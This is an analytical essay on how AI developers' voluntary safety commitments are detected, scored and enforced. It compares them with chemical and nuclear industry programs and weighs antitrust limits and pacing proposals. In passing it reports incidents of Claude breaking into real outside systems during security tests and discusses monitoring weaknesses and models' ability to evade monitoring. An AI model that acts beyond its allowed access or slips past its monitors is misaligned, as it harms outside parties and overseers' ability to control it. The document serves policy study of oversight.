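| Model | Known to exist by | Open to the public | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | 7 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos class | February 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Late July 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
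| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 15, 2026 | No release planned as of August | Unknown |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a gap of a few months is long enough to undo a pacing norm if customers switch quickly to the best AI model. But outsiders sometimes learn that a model exists before they can use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered Model 2 while it was still unreleased. Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

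Even that report was a month out of date when it appeared, Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because it described the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic has promised a report every three to six months. If each one comes out a month after the date it covers, a model that engineers start using the day after that date might not appear in a report for four to seven months.

A company also has little to breach here. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained in October that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for regulators contains nothing binding about internal use. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

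Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what has gone wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a fourth, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing records in August while gathering material to share with METR. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic therefore took about seven months to discover the January incident in its own files, and discovered it partly because an outsider had asked to see them.

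A safeguard can fail unnoticed for even longer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. Neither case was a deliberate breach of a norm. But if a company with full access to its own systems takes seven to eleven months to find a fault, rivals are unlikely to find one sooner.

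### Scoring the White House promises

The most thoroughly checked commitments are those that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

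The 16 companies averaged 53%. (The abstract on the journal's website gives 52%, but the paper's results section gives 53.3%.) OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic said it had a program against insider threats.

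The 11 companies that scored zero for protecting their model weights either did nothing or didn't describe what they did. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have a good reason to keep their security measures secret, since thieves could use the details. Some of the 11 also hardly develop models.

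High scores can mislead too. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got credit for reporting what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators.

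The study therefore measures how often outsiders could confirm that companies had kept their promises, which was about half the time. Counting silence as failure penalizes a company that keeps its promises privately, but it gives companies a reason to publish more, as customers' suspicion of silence does in Milgrom's disclosure model. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as keeping them, and suggest that each company publish a report on what it has done within about six months.

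### Nine days after the deadline

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check because they required a document by a set date. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, took February 10, 2025 as the deadline and published its findings nine days later. Ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

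These grades depend both on whether a company has published a framework, which anyone can check, and on whether its risk thresholds are specific enough, which people can reasonably disagree about. Meta and xAI did publish documents that month, so they failed at least partly because of what the documents contained.

The response was weak, since METR's count of frameworks didn't rise between March and December 2025. Several companies that missed the deadline, such as Mistral, were behind the frontier and may have seen little reason to care what safety researchers thought of them.

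### Letting an evaluator in

Someone inside the company can check things that published documents don't reveal. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, but not xAI.

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than anyone else. It used some non-public material to review the company's February 2026 report on the danger of AI automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

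METR published a second review on October 20, this time of the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its report fell far short of ruling misalignment out. They had read the internal version, which included examples missing from the public one that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

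Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal report. The terms soon improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that from October six METR staff had nearly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

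Better access didn't give the public much more to look at. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. That worry is fair, since publishing them might worsen the race that the evaluation is supposed to help control. But without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's conclusions instead of Anthropic's.

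The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its best estimate was just under 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference matters because a rough doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's own policy, and the public version left out how close Anthropic was to it. In another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

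Critics doubt that METR can do this job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reviews have been unflattering enough to suggest that these ties don't dictate its findings, but the objection about authority still applies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, didn't.

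A more basic problem, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator can establish whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model for research, but not, in the same way, whether a model is safe enough to use.

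### What a breach costs

If outsiders find out that a company has broken a norm, it might lose customers, investors or staff, or get into trouble with the press or the government. The evidence on each of these outcomes is thin, and the two most striking episodes concern rewards for restraint rather than penalties for breaking a norm.

The first is the surge in downloads of Claude in early 2026. Axios reported that the app rose to the top of Apple's chart in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. Some people surely downloaded it because they admired the refusal. But the dispute also put Anthropic's name in the news for days, and many people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity about a chatbot they had barely heard of. Others may have been protesting against the Trump administration or against OpenAI's own defense deal. The chart also doesn't show how many of the new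 users stayed or paid.

It is hard to believe that customers were rewarding safety in general, because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only the week before. If customers had been following its safety commitments closely, they should have reacted to the two decisions in opposite ways.

The second episode is the rise in Anthropic's share price on November 30, when Amodei published an essay announcing a delay in training the company's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have decided that a safer company is worth more, or that better security justifies a six-week delay. They may also have liked other parts of the essay, in which Amodei said that more than 100 additional employees would move to safety and security work and called for regulation that a large company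 could afford more easily than a small one.

Other news could have moved the price. Over the weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and investors could have read them as a sign of technical strength. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to know how much they normally move. If their daily changes had a standard deviation of 5%, they would rise or fall by at least 7% on about one day in six without any special news. A proper test would use the closing price and compare the move with those of similar companies on the same day.

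There is also little sign that investors punish a broken or weakened promise. Anthropic went public nine months after it gave up its commitment to pause, and Fortune called the listing a "blockbuster". Investors may have welcomed the change and paid more for the shares, or they may have thought it irrelevant, so the listing doesn't show that they approved.

Staff probably punish a breach more severely, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. They also reveal breaches, as Jan Leike did after leaving OpenAI. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing, some because they thought it was pushing the industry toward AI that builds its own successors. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them.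 Amodei's proposed limits on using new models to build the next ones address the same worry, so this pressure may have had some effect.

But people who resign in protest leave behind colleagues who are, on average, less likely to object. In the earlier example of 20 employees who might each reveal a skipped test, if half of them left, the chance that rivals hear about it would fall from 18% to about 10%. A company might also find it easier to ignore its norms once the people who cared most about them have left.

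Critics and journalists can act fastest, and they have won some small concessions. Developers went back to publishing system cards on time after the complaints of 2025. Anthropic later walked back a letter to Congress that had blamed Claude's break-ins on a faulty test setup and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered Calvin's list of nine complaints in October and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and two other matters better. In each case, the company could fix the problem without much money or time. But Amodei defended dropping the pause commitment, and Anthropic didn't restore it.

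Public criticism also falls hardest on companies that disclose the most. Outsiders know about the eleven-month classifier gap because Anthropic told them. They can't compare it with any similar failures at DeepSeek or xAI, which publish much less. A company that notices this may decide it is safer to say nothing, which is the opposite of what happens in Milgrom's model. Scoring silence as failure, as Wang and colleagues do, reduces that temptation a little, but only for companies that mind a low score.

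Governments could impose much larger penalties, but they have rarely done so to support these norms. The White House set up no monitoring for the 2023 commitments and no penalty for breaking them. The American government's heaviest sanction on a leading developer has been the supply chain designation it imposed on Anthropic for keeping a norm.

### Detection or punishment?

The penalty needed to deter a company from breaking a norm is larger when detection is less likely. If skipping a safety test saves a company $10 million and outsiders would notice nine times out of ten, a penalty of a little over $11 million is enough to deter the company. If they would notice only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. If nothing happens to a company that gets caught, better detection won't deter it.

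Most known breaches resemble that last case. Anyone could read Anthropic's new policy the day it came out, and The Midas Project took only nine days to list the companies that had fallen short of the Seoul commitments. METR found in early 2026 that one of Anthropic's central safety arguments was inadequate, but Anthropic was free to carry on. Embedded evaluators should make such problems easier to find, but they can't fine a company or stop a training run.

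This record is biased because it omits undiscovered breaches. Detection is still the first obstacle to enforcing norms about training and internal use, and a company that raced in secret might gain a decisive lead before anyone could penalize it. The successful cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied rarely had to punish anyone, which suggests that good monitoring can sometimes sustain an agreement with little punishment. But each cartel member knew it would lose money if the agreement collapsed, whereas an AI developer that weakens a safety promise currently has no comparable loss to fear.

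Punishment therefore seems weaker than detection. Outsiders already know about several promises that developers have weakened or failed to keep, but the companies have faced little beyond bad press and a few resignations. These consequences are enough to get a missing system card published, but probably not to make a company give up months of progress on its best model.

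## What has made voluntary standards hold in other industries, and could AI developers copy it?

Companies in other industries have also written their own safety standards, and researchers have had decades to see how well they worked. Two American programs, one for chemical companies and one for nuclear operators, make a useful comparison because both followed a disaster and included the industry's leading companies. Chemical companies that joined their program cut pollution no faster than those that didn't. Nuclear operators in theirs became much safer, but inspectors, an insurer and a powerful regulator were pushing them.

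### Chemical companies without inspectors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a voluntary program called Responsible Care. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it at the end of the decade and required every member to take part. The program's codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

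In the program's first decade, members graded their own progress and reported it to the association. No outsider had to check the reports, and the association didn't expel members for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Each year, American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to a government database. King and Lenox used these reports for thousands of chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type, and asked whether members improved faster than non-members.

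Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. They had also started out dirtier than similar companies. Emissions were falling across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if the program hadn't caused it. The same problem arises with AI developers, whose safeguards may improve after they sign a commitment simply because everyone's safeguards are improving.

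King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Heavy polluters gain the most from the good reputation that comes with membership, and if nobody checks what members do, joining is much cheaper than cleaning up.

Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger complicate this result. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that the program raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that it cut accidents by more than two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. If so, a voluntary program for AI would work best against failures that hurt the developer.

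### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. The title of the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), refers to the operators' fear that one more accident, even at the worst-run plant, could turn the public against all of them.

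Roughly every two years, the institute sends a team of about 20 to each plant for about two weeks. Some members work at other companies' plants, so they know what good practice looks like and take ideas home. The institute then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it has shown them to the operators' chief executives at closed meetings, where those responsible for badly run plants had to face their peers.

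A bad grade also costs money. The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to the institute and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes the operators share the cost of a very large accident. If the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of every other reactor must contribute, currently more than $100 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how carefully the others work.

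The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can shut a plant down, backs up the institute. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute had criticized the plant for years with little effect. In early 1988, with the plant still closed, the institute sent the company that ran it a scathing report, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked there only after the regulator had acted.

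Annual emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The decline can't all be credited to the institute, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined the institute, so unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare with members.

### What the nuclear operators had

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | White House accord of 2026 |
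| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | The company itself | Institute staff and rivals' staff | The company's own team and an outside evaluator |
| Who sees the results | The association | Every operator's chief executive | A committee of the company's board |
| Cost of a bad result | Almost none | Higher premiums and embarrassment among peers | None specified |
| Regulator behind it | Agencies that didn't enforce the codes | One that can shut a plant | None for the accord itself |

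AI developers could copy much of what has made voluntary standards hold in other industries. For example, suppose five developers set up a mutual insurer, and one of their models causes $10 billion in damage. If they split the bill equally, each pays $2 billion, so all five have reason to inspect one another. But the developer at fault pays only a fifth of the damage, which weakens its own reason to be careful. The insurer would therefore need to charge careless developers more, which would require inspectors who could identify them.

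Other advantages would be harder to copy. In the 1980s most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an operator could teach another how to run a safer plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and often regard their methods as secrets. An accident at one developer may frighten people away from AI in general, but it may also send them to a rival.

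Nuclear safety was also good for business. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity, and American plants ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Safety work that makes AI agents more reliable should pay off in the same way. Slowing development probably won't, so the nuclear case gives little reason to expect a voluntary limit on the speed of development to last.

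### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the commitment introduced in the first section, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for what it calls four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

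1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They must also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

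The third layer improves on Responsible Care in the 1990s. But under the accord, each company need only "partner with" an evaluator.

That wording, from Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, apparently lets each company choose its own evaluator, so a company that dislikes a harsh one could look for a gentler one. The nuclear operators couldn't do this because one institute graded them all.

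The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The six companies already had several of the practices in place, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Anyone studying whether the accord works will therefore face King and Lenox's problem, with only six signers.

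It also sets no limit on speed, so a company could satisfy all four layers while developing more capable models as fast as it can.

The most promising part of the accord may be the companies' promise to meet regularly and establish standards. If a shared evaluator showed all six chief executives every company's results at those meetings, the accord would start to resemble the nuclear institute. The accord also says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, so a regulator could follow.

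The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, is weaker in some ways. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not.

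### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some kinds without asking whether the agreement did any good, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

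An agreement to delay models closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers a plan by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then pause similar work. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange these pauses.

| Arrangement | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
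| --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable, and courts might apply the per se rule |
| Each signs with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

The rule of reason probably leaves room for a lot of other cooperation. Felstead thinks developers are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or building models together for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But investigations are expensive, and both the government and private companies can sue, so legal uncertainty alone may deter developers from cooperating.

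An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. AI developers would therefore have to argue that their agreement improves competition, perhaps by giving customers products they can trust, and not only that it makes the world safer.

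The president's approval gives little protection either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The six companies can discuss testing standards at their meetings with some confidence, but agreeing on release dates would be far riskier.

#### Felstead's proposals

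Congress has already relaxed antitrust law for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit what they might have to pay to actual damages instead of triple damages. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary, open to review and triggered only by a specific danger.

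A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would let AI developers share information about the risks of frontier models without breaking antitrust rules. It is modeled on a 2015 law that does the same for information about cyberattacks. The bill would help developers warn one another, but it wouldn't clearly allow them to pause development together.

The two federal antitrust agencies could act sooner than Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests new ones with a safe harbor for AI safety research. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to comment on a specific plan in advance. Neither step would stop a private lawsuit, and a later administration could take a different position.

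#### When "safety" protects the companies

Antitrust lawyers have good reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to share research on pollution controls as cover for delaying those controls. Under the agreement, no carmaker had to fear that another would install better equipment first. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

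AI developers could misuse a safety agreement in a similar way. If the leaders agree to stop at their current level of capability, none of them has to spend more to stay ahead, and customers may pay higher prices for older models. A limit on everyone could also stop a newcomer from overtaking them. Even safety rules written in good faith can favor large companies, because a $20 million audit costs 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

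These dangers are a reason to write agreements carefully rather than avoid them. Exempting small developers reduces the burden on newcomers, and an expiry date stops a temporary pause from becoming a permanent cartel. The companies that profit from the pause also shouldn't be the only ones who can extend it.

### Pledges that wait for rivals

A company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do could promise exactly that. Suppose companies A, B and C each consider delaying their next model by three months. Racing is worth 3 to a company whatever the others do. Delaying is worth 4 if all three delay, and nothing if any of them races.

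A could make an ordinary pledge, which binds immediately, or a conditional one, which binds only once B and C have made the same pledge.

| What A gets | A makes no pledge | A makes an ordinary pledge | A makes a conditional pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B and C both join | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| At least one refuses | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average if each has an 80% chance of joining | 3 | 2.56 | 3.64 |

Both rivals join 64% of the time, which isn't enough to justify an ordinary pledge. But the conditional pledge can't leave A worse off than making no pledge. B and C are in the same position, so all three have reason to sign even if they don't trust each other to go first. Treaties often work this way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect only after enough countries had ratified it.

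The pledge solves the problem of going first, but inspectors are still needed to stop a company from secretly racing once the pledge binds. The pledge also gives each company a veto. If each company independently has an 80% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 51% with three companies and only 33% with five. Leaving out the least willing company makes the pledge more likely to take effect, but that company can then race while the others wait. A company that prefers a race to mutual restraint won't sign, though the others would at least learn what it wants from its refusal.

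Conditional pledges also carry more legal risk than ordinary ones. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court found that the distributors had conspired by going along with the demands, even without direct proof that they had spoken to each other. A public pledge that is conditional on two named rivals matching it could look like a similar invitation. Felstead's exception for safety pauses would probably help most here.

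No frontier developer seems to have made such a pledge by December 5, 2026. Felstead points to a clause in OpenAI's charter in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. But that promise depends on how close the other project is, regardless of whether it has promised the same, and OpenAI hasn't defined which projects would qualify. Anthropic's current policy comes closer in one respect, since its promise to delay depends partly on its rivals' safeguards, but rivals can't trigger that delay just by signing a pledge. Hassabis said in an interview that he would probably support a pause if everyone else paused, but he didn't commit to one.

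### Laws that stop a retreat

A law can keep a voluntary practice in place after companies lose interest in it. Three sets of rules now do this for safety frameworks, at least in part.

| Rule | What it requires of the largest developers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 1, 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
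| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model, assess severe risks, and go ahead only if they are acceptable | Voluntary since July 2025, but the law behind it is binding, and regulators have been able to fine companies since August 2026 |

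SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework and follow it. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for regulators, so some promises in their main policies may have no legal force.

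The fines are small, too. A developer that earns $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The law's more important effect may be that a company now risks a lawsuit from the state's attorney general if it quietly ignores its own policy.

The European code is the closest of the three to the nuclear arrangement, because a company that doesn't sign must still show regulators that it complies with the law. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. But companies set many of their own risk thresholds, so regulators may have trouble proving that a threshold is too lax.

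Congress could undo the American part of this. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national AI policy that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted that approach without adding federal safety requirements, developers could again drop their safety frameworks in the United States, though those that sell in Europe would still need one there.

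### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal rules that would go much further. The argument for them rests partly on the danger of "the defection of one company", as quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved perfectly, one careless developer could still endanger the public. Amodei wants the law to include:

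- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, internal use or further training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would get roughly the same access as employees.
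- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three would give AI something like the nuclear industry's inspectors and regulator. The last two go further by limiting speed. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

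Lifland supports the first three principles but expects fights over blocked models, because nobody can yet measure the models' risks well. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a danger threshold. Inspectors could check a cap by counting chips, which is easier than judging whether a safeguard is good enough.

The waiting period may delay superintelligence by less than its length suggests, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day version by 37 days. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On these figures, even one extra year would require a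 wait of about six months, and probably longer, because each added day of waiting seems to add less delay than the one before. This estimate and Lifland's both use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposal outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say that AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Until a bill passes, the waiting period binds only Anthropic, as an experiment.

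### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with measuring them

OpenAI's proposal relies more on the developers. Altman and Brockman want them to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

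The suggested yardstick, perplexity, came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for industry-wide limits a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both.

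Perplexity appeals to companies trying to coordinate because it gives them a single number to compare. It also reflects improvements in training methods that a limit on computing power would miss. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores while admitting that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and called this a response "in kind". The reply took less than two weeks and is one of the clearest cases on record of a developer copying a rival's openness and crediting the rival. But sharing a loss curve is much easier than obeying a limit based on it.

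Kaplan thinks loss is a useful research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. One is that it measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

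Companies could also cheat. Kaplan says a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Stigler saw the same problem in cartels, where a company keeps to the agreed price but competes on something else.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. So a badly chosen limit could make models more dangerous even if every company obeyed it.

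Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but add a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions are closer to what people fear but harder for rivals to verify. The last is especially hard to verify, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful in assessing it.
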